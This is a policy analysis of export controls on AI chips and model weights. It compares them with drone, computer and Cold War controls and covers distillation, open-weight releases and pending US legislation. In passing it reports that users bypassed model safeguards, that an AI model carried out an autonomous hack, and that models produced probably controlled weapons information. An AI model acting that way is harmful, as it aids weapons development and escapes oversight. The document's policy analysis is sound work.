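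Suppose a missile manufacturer labels its own radar images of ships and uses them to train a guidance model. The choice of images and labels shows what the model is for, and the missile depends on the model, so both the data and the model probably need a licence. The learning algorithm probably doesn't, because developers use it for many other purposes. Brockmann notes that arms producers often prepare or commission their own training data, which makes such cases easier to judge.

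| Item | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic learning algorithm | No licence | Too many uses to be "required" for one controlled item, and usually public |
| Raw, general data | No licence | Not tied to a controlled item |
| Data labelled for a particular weapon | Licence likely | The labels can show a controlled purpose |
| Model trained for a particular weapon | Licence likely | Someone designed it for a controlled item |
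| General-purpose language model | Usually no licence | Designed for a wide range of uses, even if armed forces adopt it |

The most capable AI models are in the last row. Governments could interpret the tests more broadly, and some already apply them more strictly than others. But Brockmann warns that controlling every widely useful model would seriously disrupt trade and AI development.

Governments also generally exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, the latter because they can't usefully restrict what anyone can already read. The diffusion rule's treatment of open weights followed the public-domain exemption. As a result, a company that needs a licence to send a model to one foreign customer may not need one to publish it for everyone.

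Catch-all controls can still apply to an unlisted model. The multilateral standards Brockmann describes apply these controls to assistance with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their delivery systems, and to military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo. China is not under one, so the military clause does not cover its armed forces.

Even a clear rule is hard to enforce when the export is a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive and would take a little more than two hours to send over an ordinary business connection of one gigabit per second. Because no customs officer sees the file leave, authorities have to audit the exporter's computers afterwards, using digital forensics. Brockmann also points out that some companies and researchers don't realise they are exporters.

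He suggests that governments publish how they interpret the two tests and add list entries for particular sensitive uses, such as facial recognition. Governments would first have to agree on which uses are unacceptable. Years of discussion about autonomous weapons have not produced such an agreement.

### Four ways a capability can cross a border

An export licence works best when a company openly sends closed weights to a foreign customer or data centre. But the leading American developers mostly keep their weights and sell access to their models, and foreign rivals can gain those models' capabilities in other ways.

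| Route | What the recipient gets | What an export licence can do |
|---|---|---|
| Release of open weights | The whole model | Nothing once the weights are public |
| Theft | The whole model | Impose security conditions on weights that a company stores abroad |
| Access through an online service | Answers from the model | Restrict access, if the law treats access as an export |
| Training on another model's outputs | Some of the model's abilities | Very little, because the users hide who they are |

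**Open release.** In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) stresses that a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them. The American government could act only before publication, and its export rules exempt published weights. It cannot use those rules to stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model in China.

Export licensing doesn't directly prevent the theft of model weights, because thieves don't apply for licences. The diffusion rule's security standards would have made theft harder at data centres abroad, but export conditions don't normally apply to weights that stay in the United States, where the leading American developers do much of their work. Licensing can still affect insiders, because letting a foreign employee copy the weights probably counts as an export even inside the country.

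**Online access.** On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, an American AI developer, a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The order came after researchers found that users could get around the models' safeguards (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

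The order's legal basis was weak. In the United States, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner counts as an export, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases neither. The user never sees the weights, and BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department had also cited a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries, but the order covered all foreign nationals.

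The government's best reply may be that users can collect enough of a model's answers to train a copy. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but American rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department dropped the order a week later, but it had shown that it could cut off access to a model worldwide before any court decided whether it had the power to do so.

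There is more support for a narrower theory, that some individual answers may contain information that already needs a licence. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests of models from four leading American developers. Without any attempt to bypass its safeguards, every model produced information in at least one category that an expert thought would probably count as controlled weapons data. Nobody built the items to check that the answers were accurate. If the expert was right, the developer may be responsible for an illegal export each time its model gives such an answer. But classifying one answer can take an expert hours, and the developer often doesn't know the user's nationality or location.

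**Training on outputs.** Developers can train one model to imitate another's answers. This method, called distillation, is often legitimate. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google disclosed similar activity, and that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

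Anthropic's figures imply an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a business customer. The Chinese developers were already evading the company's own ban, so a licence requirement would have made the activity a more serious offence without making it easier to detect. Just Security therefore recommends penalties after the fact. BIS could first restrict the developers' purchases of American technology by adding them to its Entity List, and the president could then impose financial sanctions. The article concedes that listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks, and that nobody outside the companies can easily measure how much distillation improves a model.

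### Open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are among the best known, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that Baidu, which had kept its models closed, has begun to release the weights of some of its flagship models. American companies including Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI have also published open models, as has Mistral in France.

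Open models trail the leading closed ones by months. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the gap was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. Since 2023, Chinese models have been about seven months behind the American frontier on average, according to Just Security. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quotes an assessment that Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, was "pretty much on par" with the best public models from early that year. This suggests a gap of around half a year with public models. The gap with what exists inside American companies is larger, because developers also have stronger models that they have not released.

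Keeping closed weights from China therefore delays access to a given level of capability by perhaps six months to a year. Sytsma's RAND study, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), explains why the delay is temporary. Once one developer has shown that a capability is possible, better chips, better algorithms and shared knowledge make it cheaper to reproduce, so more people can afford it. A delay can still be useful if others prepare during it, for example by fixing software flaws that the newest models can find.

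Few publishers of open-weight models test them enough to know what they are releasing. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the testing standards they propose, and most met none. Failing to meet these standards doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but the lack of testing often leaves governments with little information on which to base a control.

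### Attempts to extend the government's authority

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to cooperate voluntarily with federal security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing before release, Mills reports. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic.

The voluntary testing programme that the White House presented in August covers only closed models. The likely reason, according to Tech Brew, is that anyone who downloads open weights can remove the safeguards, so reviewing those safeguards would achieve little. That argument is weaker for dangerous abilities, which remain in the weights and which testers could still look for.

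Several proposals in Congress would go further:

- A House bill announced in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Its sponsors introduced it after an autonomous hack by an OpenAI model, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September.
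- The American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, would replace some voluntary cooperation with legal requirements.
- Another bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026)).

A power to block the release of model weights could fill the largest gap in export law, because it would apply before the weights became public. It would also settle whether the government may restrict access to a model without treating that access as an export. But it would work mainly on developers with a presence in the United States, and the strongest open models come from China.

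The administration has considered acting against those models too. Some officials suggested restrictions in retaliation for distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Sanctions could punish the Chinese companies and discourage American firms from hosting their models, but they would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

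### Objections from developers, researchers and lawyers

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla, published a letter opposing "premature restrictions on open models". ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that they thought such restrictions would stifle competition and push innovation to other countries. More than 230 others later signed the letter. Many of the signatories profit from open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft rents out computing power.

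But the argument does not depend on those interests. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build an advanced model, so they will adapt one that someone else has published. Just Security argues that if American developers stop publishing, those users will turn to Chinese models, while China continues to progress. This is a strong argument against an American ban on open release because the Chinese models are already available and only months behind.

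This argument is weaker against safety requirements than against a ban. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also argues that a ban would be a terrible idea, but finds no reason to excuse open models from reducing foreseeable risks. A developer can test a model before publishing it without restricting who can use it.

Researchers also worry about the effect on international cooperation. International teams built many of the leading models, and volunteers in several countries maintain much of the open-source software behind them. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that broad, unclear controls could break up this cooperation and lead friendly countries to build alternatives. The June order, for example, applied to foreign employees working in Anthropic's own offices. Requiring export licenses for open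 models would also force developers to check who was downloading them, which Just Security says would defeat the purpose of open access.

Lawyers disagree about whether the US First Amendment protects model weights. One Lawfare article treats language models as "pure speech" because developers make them from human expression and they produce more of it. Under that view, courts would uphold a restriction only if the government had a compelling reason for it and had drawn it narrowly. Rozenshtein (2024) replies in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly give instructions to a machine. His view seems stronger for weights themselves, because no one can learn an argument by reading a trillion numbers.

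The government could still lose in court over how it restricts model weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they class limits on open release as a prior restraint. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop publication in advance instead of punishing harm afterwards. In 1999 a federal appeals panel struck down export licensing of encryption source code on this ground, although the full court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

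*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. Courts that have accepted licensing of films and other expression have required quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models through a confidential letter, without warning.

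## Where the drone record applies to AI and where it does not

James Lewis, an export control specialist at the think tank CEPA, draws the most direct comparison between drones and chips. Washington refused to sell drones to Turkey, so Turkey built its own drone industry, and Lewis thinks similar refusals created powerful competitors in Israel and China. He expects chip controls to strengthen China's chip and AI industries in the same way.

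Drones are one of six cases on his list, along with machine tools, satellites, encryption, computer chips and commercial satellite imagery. He argues that in each case officials underestimated how well other countries could find substitutes. After 1997, for example, the United States blocked satellite exports to China and attached heavy conditions to European satellites with American components. The EU subsidised its own component makers, and foreign manufacturers advertised their satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning free of American arms export rules. Some smaller American suppliers left the business, while China continued its Long March rocket programme.

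Lewis first aimed the list at the AI Diffusion Rule, then republished it as *H200* during the debate over selling that Nvidia chip to China. The diffusion rule would have limited sales to countries such as India and Poland, with the risk that they would buy from another supplier, as Jordan and the UAE bought drones from China. For the H200 decision, Turkey is the closer parallel, because China is both the customer and the likely competitor.

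Turkey is also the only one of his three drone competitors that fits the argument well. Israel and China did not need an American refusal to start building drones, and even for Turkey a refusal could provide only the motive to build them. War on the Rocks, an American defence site, attributes the rise of the Turkish drone maker Baykar to sustained government support, privileged access to research and permissive export rules.

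His encryption case, however, suggests that companies can win back a market lost to export controls. By his account, American software companies lost ground to foreign ones until the government lifted its restrictions in 1999, and then outcompeted them. American drone makers have recovered much more slowly since 2020, with Qatar and the UAE still waiting for their orders years later.

Lewis concedes that controls can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products less capable, but he thinks these effects are too small to justify the damage. He also accepts that a few controls have worked, such as those on designs for military jet engine components, which restricted the know-how for building the components as well as the finished products. In an earlier article, *The End of Export Controls*, he recommended selling chips to China "but not their production technology". He and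 his opponents therefore disagree little about lithography machines, which may matter more than the chips.

RAND also treats the two technologies together in a February 2026 report, *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, RAND finds that the United States no longer has a technological monopoly, so overly strict controls could weaken US industry and push partners towards Chinese products. RAND recommends shifting the controls' focus from widely available hardware to specialised military training data, and giving BIS more money and technical staff.

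This advice applies better to the AI inside a drone than to the AI in a data centre. A drone can recognise targets using a small processor far below any chip threshold, while the data needed to train it is much harder to buy. The chips that train the largest models, by contrast, are far from widely available.

### Suppliers and substitutes

A drone good enough to hunt insurgents needs an engine, a camera, a radio link and a few light missiles. Many countries can make or buy these. When Canada withheld the TB2's camera turret, Baykar was testing a Turkish one within about a month.

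An advanced AI chip depends on far fewer suppliers than a drone does. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* names six leading producers of advanced semiconductors, four American and two South Korean, and describes a supply chain concentrated in the United States and a few allied countries. The machines that make the chips come from even fewer companies. Before the 2022 controls, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, identified chipmaking equipment as likely to be a highly effective point of control.

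The buyers' needs differ too. A government fighting insurgents needs a certain number of adequate drones, and once it has them, a better American model adds only a little. A company training AI models competes with others that keep buying more compute. It can make up for slower chips by linking more of them, but that takes more electricity and better links. Chinese substitutes therefore have to match American chips in total output, which is where Chinese factories are weakest.

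FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, makes this case. It argues that the controls were meant to slow China's progress, not end it, and that China cannot mass-produce a chip comparable to the leading American ones without extreme ultraviolet lithography. It adds that Huawei's chips have slower memory, weaker interconnects and immature software. Its evidence on DeepSeek is shakier. FDD says DeepSeek's flagship models relied on A100-era capacity from before the controls or on rentals abroad, but DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s, which Nvidia designed for China after the controls began.

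China's chip programme is the best evidence against this argument. Li reported that Chinese chips held more than half of China's AI chip market by July 2026 (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, 2026). Deng expected Huawei and Cambricon to dominate sales of chips for AI servers (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, 2026). Analysts cited by Tom's Hardware forecast that Chinese accelerators would supply 90% of the domestic market (*China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

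Domestic suppliers' market share is a poor measure of substitution, however, because it rises whenever imports fall. Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia assumed no data centre computing revenue from China in its fourth-quarter outlook (Chen, 2026, *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*). If Chinese companies bought no foreign chips, domestic suppliers would have the whole market even if their factories made no more than before.

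Completed training runs are better evidence. Jeong (2026), writing for the South Korean news site iNews24 and citing Chinese state media, describes three:

- China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion weights on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.
- Meituan, a food delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 Chinese accelerators.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, finished the first stage of training for a model called Seed-OSS on Chinese chips.

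At a TPP of about 12,500 per chip, China Telecom's cluster had about 102 million TPP, three times as much as the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3. So Chinese companies can now do on Huawei chips what DeepSeek did on Nvidia chips two years earlier. This shows more about Chinese design and software than about Chinese manufacturing, because Huawei could have built the whole cluster from dies made in Taiwan. Each 910C combines two dies, so the cluster needed 16,384 dies, less than 1 per cent of the two million or more that TSMC made for companies acting on Huawei's behalf.

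Software is probably the part of the gap China can close fastest. Most developers have written their programs for Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software, so changing suppliers means rewriting and testing a lot of code. Jeong reports that FlagOS, a system from a Beijing institute, now supports 35 AI chips from 21 manufacturers. More than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted a SenseTime model to their products by the day of its release in November. But the model was small, at nine billion weights, and running a model is much easier than training one.

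Memory is harder to judge. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, reported third-quarter revenue of 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), more than seven times as much as a year earlier (Zhang 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). The company credited both higher output and higher prices during a shortage, and total revenue does not measure how much high-bandwidth memory it can make for AI chips.

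Chinese developers still complain of shortages. Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, gave its M4 model 50 points out of 100 and called a lack of compute the model's biggest constraint.

Lewis is right that the controls have encouraged Chinese substitution. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* explains that China had long wanted to depend less on American technology, but that the controls sped up the effort and won over Chinese companies and researchers who had been less committed to it. A Chinese AI company that could buy any Nvidia chip had little reason to assign engineers to Huawei's software. Investors expect the latest rules to have a similar effect. Shares in Huawei's suppliers and other Chinese chip companies rose sharply after the November rule, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*.

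It is harder to tell whether this encouragement outweighs the chips that the controls withhold. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, allows a rough test. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they smuggle and rent. In one scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces its controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences.

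| American lead in compute, 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled renting | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If Lewis is entirely right and Chinese production grows fast only when Washington is strict, the choice is between the top left and bottom right of the table, and the American lead in 2030 is fivefold either way. Strict enforcement would still give a larger lead before then, about 12 times in 2027 compared with a peak of 7 under looser enforcement. If China's industry grows at the same rate under both policies, strict enforcement gives the larger lead in either column. These are scenarios with rounded results, and a stronger Chinese industry would still matter after 2030. But they suggest that the drone argument would have to be true in an extreme form to defeat the case for chip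 controls within this decade.

Controls on model weights would work less well than the drone record suggests. A government that couldn't get an American drone had to find another seller and pay for the aircraft, whereas anyone refused American weights can download a Chinese model for free. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release of Kimi K3 had packed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle.

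Chinese developers appear to do more than copy American models, so Washington may not be able to slow them just by stopping the copying. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve a model only so far and does not fully explain China's progress. American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese developers' technical reports, and Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022.

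The brief restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows how availability elsewhere can weaken a control. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, thinks the order was hard to sustain because comparable capabilities remained available from others. That was probably only part of the reason, since Anthropic had also agreed to additional safeguards and the government faced a lawsuit. More broadly, Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

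### Thresholds that age

The 500 kg limit for drones became outdated because buyers wanted drones to carry light missiles, not nuclear warheads, while the endurance limit for small drones became outdated as consumer products improved. In August 2026, BIS admitted that its controls "have not kept pace with the advancement of the commercial UAV market", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Drone Export Controls to Bolster Defense Industrial Base*. The law firm connected the relaxed drone controls with the administration's decision to license advanced AI chips for China.

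As chips improve, a fixed chip threshold covers more and more ordinary products, so companies press the government to raise it. Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, points out that the October 2022 rules defined advanced processor manufacturing as 16 or 14 nanometres (a label for generations of chip technology) when leading factories were already at 7 and 5. Triolo works for a consultancy that advises businesses, but the dates when factories reached each generation support his point.

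Meanwhile, better algorithms achieve the same results with less compute, which is a reason to lower the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments could enforce an international AI agreement, finds that a falling limit makes hidden computing capacity especially hard to detect. Detection also gets harder as better hardware fits the same compute into smaller sites, and as training methods that need less communication between chips allow those sites to be more scattered. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability halved every year, a limit meant to catch it would have to fall by seven-eighths in three years, while ordinary desktop chips got faster.

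No fixed number can satisfy both demands. Officials who controlled drone exports never faced this problem, because better software does not make warheads lighter every year.

Both drone and chip makers designed products to fit under the export limits. China and Israel sold drones just short of Category I, and Nvidia sold the A800, H800 and H20. Washington had no authority over Chinese and Israeli drone makers, and it needed the consent of the other MTCR partners to change the threshold. But Nvidia is an American company under a purely American rule, and BIS closed each gap within a year or two. These repeated corrections are why the chip rules still restrict anything, though Triolo treats them as a sign that the policy was badly designed. If the October 2022 rule had never been updated, the H800 would have stayed on sale in China indefinitely.

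The limit on model weights was outdated before companies had to comply, since DeepSeek had already built a competitive model far below the limit. Developers could also avoid the control by publishing the weights, without having to redesign the model.

### Pressure on the government that imposes the control

General Atomics and a few other companies lobbied for years to sell more drones, and hardly any American business gained when the government refused a sale. Nvidia has far more money at stake. The government also has a larger financial interest in chip sales than any administration had in selling Reapers, because it collects a 25 per cent tariff on sales of the H200 in China. CNAS (2026) found that only two products, the H200 and AMD's MI325X, met both the licensing rule and the conditions for that tariff.

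Pressure from companies can weaken enforcement without changing a rule. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities on its Entity List on 23 November, after the reports came out.

But AI companies, unlike drone makers, are divided over export controls. Rhodium Group places Anthropic among those who want tighter controls while the United States still has a large lead in compute, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among those who think tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance. American model developers compete with Chinese ones, so they can gain commercially from the same restriction that costs Nvidia sales, which gives chip controls wealthy defenders. Beijing's policy of turning away American chips also weakens the case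 for loosening the controls, since there is less revenue to win.

For model weights, the commercial pressure is over access and publication. A narrow control on closed weights would cost the leading developers little, because they sell access to their models rather than the weights themselves, although the wider package of controls in the diffusion rule met strong opposition.

The MTCR gave every partner a veto over changes to its text, and suppliers outside the regime could ignore it. Chip controls have no common text to veto, but the Netherlands and Japan could undermine them by selling more chipmaking machines, and China can retaliate. On 4 April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earth elements and magnets made from them, which American manufacturers use in missile guidance and many other products. Triolo presents this as a response to the technology controls,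 but it came two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so the controls were at most one cause. Still, Jordan had no comparable way to retaliate when Washington refused to sell it Reapers. A target that can hurt the United States has something close to an informal veto, and Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to help keep American policy muddled.

American officials have been free to loosen controls on drones, chips and model weights. They reinterpreted the drone rule twice without changing the MTCR text. For chips they don't need to reinterpret anything, because BIS can rewrite its own rule, as it did for the H200. It can tighten a rule just as quickly, as it did in November 2026. For weights, the Commerce Department dropped one control by press release and imposed another by letter.

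A looser rule does not guarantee sales, though. Triolo reports that by late February officials had approved no H200 exports under the January rule because of its conditions. Drone orders also stalled after the 2020 reinterpretation.

| Condition | AI chips compared with drones | Model weights compared with drones |
|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Fewer, and mostly in allied countries | More, including Chinese developers who give models away |
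| Difficulty of substitution | Much greater, mainly because of manufacturing | Much less, with a delay of months |
| Ageing of the threshold | Faster, with pressure to raise and lower it | Faster still |
| Products designed to fit under it | Similar, but BIS can respond | Easier, through efficient training or publication |
| Commercial pressure | Stronger, but the industry is divided | Weak for selling closed weights, strong for access and open release |
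| Outsiders and vetoes | No formal veto, but allies must help and China can retaliate | Washington cannot stop Chinese developers from publishing |
| Freedom to reinterpret | Greater, in both directions | Greater, though courts may limit it |

Chip controls have some advantages over drone controls, mostly technical, and some disadvantages, mostly political. The drone record is therefore a better guide to how Washington might abandon chip controls than to how quickly China could make them useless. For model weights, the technical conditions for control are worse than they ever were for large drones.

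### Sytsma's model of how controls fail

Sytsma's RAND study of August 2026 describes how a control can weaken even if nobody changes the policy. Each state, company or criminal group compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As that cost falls, more of them find the capability worth having, but the government is prepared to tolerate only some of them. As the number of unwanted buyers grows, so does the burden of stopping them, which may eventually exceed what the government can sustain.

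Sytsma concludes that such a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The conditions may be the following, though this list is inferred from his argument and is not his own: costs keep falling, so that unwanted demand grows; enforcement becomes more expensive as the number of unwanted buyers rises; and that expense exceeds what the government will pay. Governments can do little about the general fall in costs, but they can choose cheaper enforcement methods and provide more money for enforcement.

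The following illustration uses invented figures. A capability costs $100 million to reproduce at first, and the cost halves every year. Ten actors value it at $100 million or more, and each halving of the cost doubles the number who want it. The government trusts the first ten and spends $2 million a year on stopping each of the others, from a budget of $200 million. The last column assumes an export control that doubles the cost of acquiring the capability.

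| Year | Cost without a control | Actors who want it | Unwanted actors | Enforcement cost | Enforcement cost with the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100m | 10 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $50m | 20 | 10 | $20m | $0 |
| 2 | $25m | 40 | 30 | $60m | $20m |
| 3 | $12.5m | 80 | 70 | $140m | $60m |
| 4 | $6.3m | 160 | 150 | **$300m** | $140m |
| 5 | $3.1m | 320 | 310 | **$620m** | **$300m** |

Enforcement costs exceed the budget in year 4 without the control and in year 5 with it. Doubling the cost of the capability delays the overrun by exactly one halving period, which is a year here, and a control that made the capability ten times as expensive would delay it by about 3.3 years. Halving the cost of enforcement per actor would also delay it by a year. But if officials could enforce the rule by watching a few factories for a fixed $150 million a year, they would never exceed the budget, however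 many actors wanted the capability.

That last case is why lithography matters so much. The number of companies that can make the most advanced lithography machines does not rise with the number of people who want AI. Enforcement against smuggling is more like the table, because each new intermediary needs investigating, and enforcement against copied weights is worse.

The model also fits the missile record. Sytsma notes that higher costs change the decisions of actors who only just find a capability worth acquiring. Argentina and South Africa gave up rockets that had become expensive and commercially doubtful, while North Korea carried on. China's interest in AI is far stronger than that of such marginal actors, so raising its costs will not persuade it to stop. Chip controls can only limit how much compute its money buys.

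However, this model does not match the purpose of the chip controls. Sytsma wants to keep a particular dangerous capability from untrustworthy actors, whereas the chip rules are meant to keep China behind a moving frontier. Chinese developers can reach every American capability some months late while the American lead in compute stays the same or grows. A government judging the controls by that lead would call this a success, but one worried about a specific capability, such as help with biological weapons, would call it a delay. Sytsma recommends using the delay to build safeguards and defences.

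### The computer controls of the 1990s

Chip controls have a closer precedent than drones. In the 1990s the United States used a threshold in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, to restrict exports of fast computers to China and other countries. Like TPP, MTOPS was a calculated measure of speed.

Lewis identifies two faults in the limit on computer performance. Buyers could link several computers or chips below the limit to get the performance of one above it. Ordinary products also kept exceeding the limit, so the government had to keep raising it. In 1998, American exporters had to notify the government before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to China. By 2002, the threshold was 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times as high.

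BIS has dealt with the first fault better this time. Performance density covers small chips that a buyer might combine, and the November 2026 rule adds up the chips across a data centre. The second fault remains but should cause less trouble for now. The old threshold caught machines sold to the public in shops, as the drone endurance limit did until August 2026. By contrast, AI chips above the current limits mostly go into servers costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, and their manufacturers can keep track of large customers.

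Lewis adds that the old controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry, which now ranks third in the world by output. But the same history supports his opponents, because China has had the motive and the money for about three decades and its factories still cannot make the most advanced chips in large numbers. Controls on finished computers failed within a few years, while controls on the best production equipment have held much longer. The MTCR's founders made a similar distinction when they discouraged exports of large missiles but banned exports of the factories that make them.

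### Cold War controls

CoCom, the West's Cold War export control committee, lasted from 1949 to 1994. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) finds little hard evidence on whether its controls worked, and cites a former CIA economist who recalled that the agency was "consistently bearish" about them. The United States often failed to persuade other countries to join, and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc.

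Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control work, gave a more favourable estimate. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of what CoCom implies for controls on China, he calculated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. But Mountain was assessing his own programme, and the CIA found soon afterwards that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

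*Hard Then, Harder Now* draws three lessons. Control lists grow, which makes them harder to enforce and gives partners a reason to defect. The target still gets many of the goods through smuggling, spying and third countries. And partners quarrel, especially when Washington applies its rules to their companies. In the best-known violation of CoCom's rules, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines that American investigators linked to quieter submarine propellers. Lewis uses the same episode to argue against tighter controls, because the ones that followed it hurt American machine tool makers.

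Drones are typical of these cases in one respect. Controls delayed purchases and raised costs, but determined buyers found other ways to get the technology. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand et al., 2023) reaches much the same judgement about denying technology in general: it slowed determined buyers but rarely stopped them, and it encouraged them to develop their own.

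The drone rule loosened in a less typical way. Washington amended its computer thresholds openly and often, while CoCom tended to add items and closed only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. CoCom lasted 45 years despite leaks because its members faced a common enemy. The MTCR named no enemy, so an exporter could always argue that a particular buyer was harmless. Chip controls have a named target, which should make them easier for Washington to defend at home. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that allies see China as a less direct threat than the Soviet Union was, and trade far more with China than they did with the Soviet Union.

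China also differs from the Soviet Union in how well it can use the technology it obtains. The study attributes the Soviet lag less to the embargo than to an economy that could not absorb foreign technology or spread it through industry. Chinese companies can do both. DeepSeek trained a leading model on chips that Nvidia had deliberately slowed down, and Huawei recovered from American sanctions that commentators had called lethal. Each chip that gets past the controls is therefore likely to help China more than a smuggled computer helped the Soviet Union.

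## Proposals for controls that last

The drone rule's thresholds stayed fixed for decades while the aircraft, buyers and sellers changed, and its most powerful backer eventually stopped applying it as written. Proposals for longer-lasting AI controls address nearly all of these problems. Some are only ideas, but three bills were close to passing Congress in December 2026: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act.

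*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers were adding three measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so anything in the final text is very likely to become law. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, agreed to the measures on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's more cautious report that Scott had signalled his support for the bills. On either account, the measures are not yet law. In 2025 Congress left a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing.

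### Thresholds that move

The MTCR's limits had no expiry date, and changing them required every partner's consent. Regularly scheduled reviews would make officials justify or change each limit. They would take little beyond staff time, though they would also give companies a regular occasion to lobby. The schedule has to keep up with the technology. In the late 1990s Congress made presidents wait 180 days before raising the export threshold for computers, then cut the wait to 60 days because computers were improving too fast.

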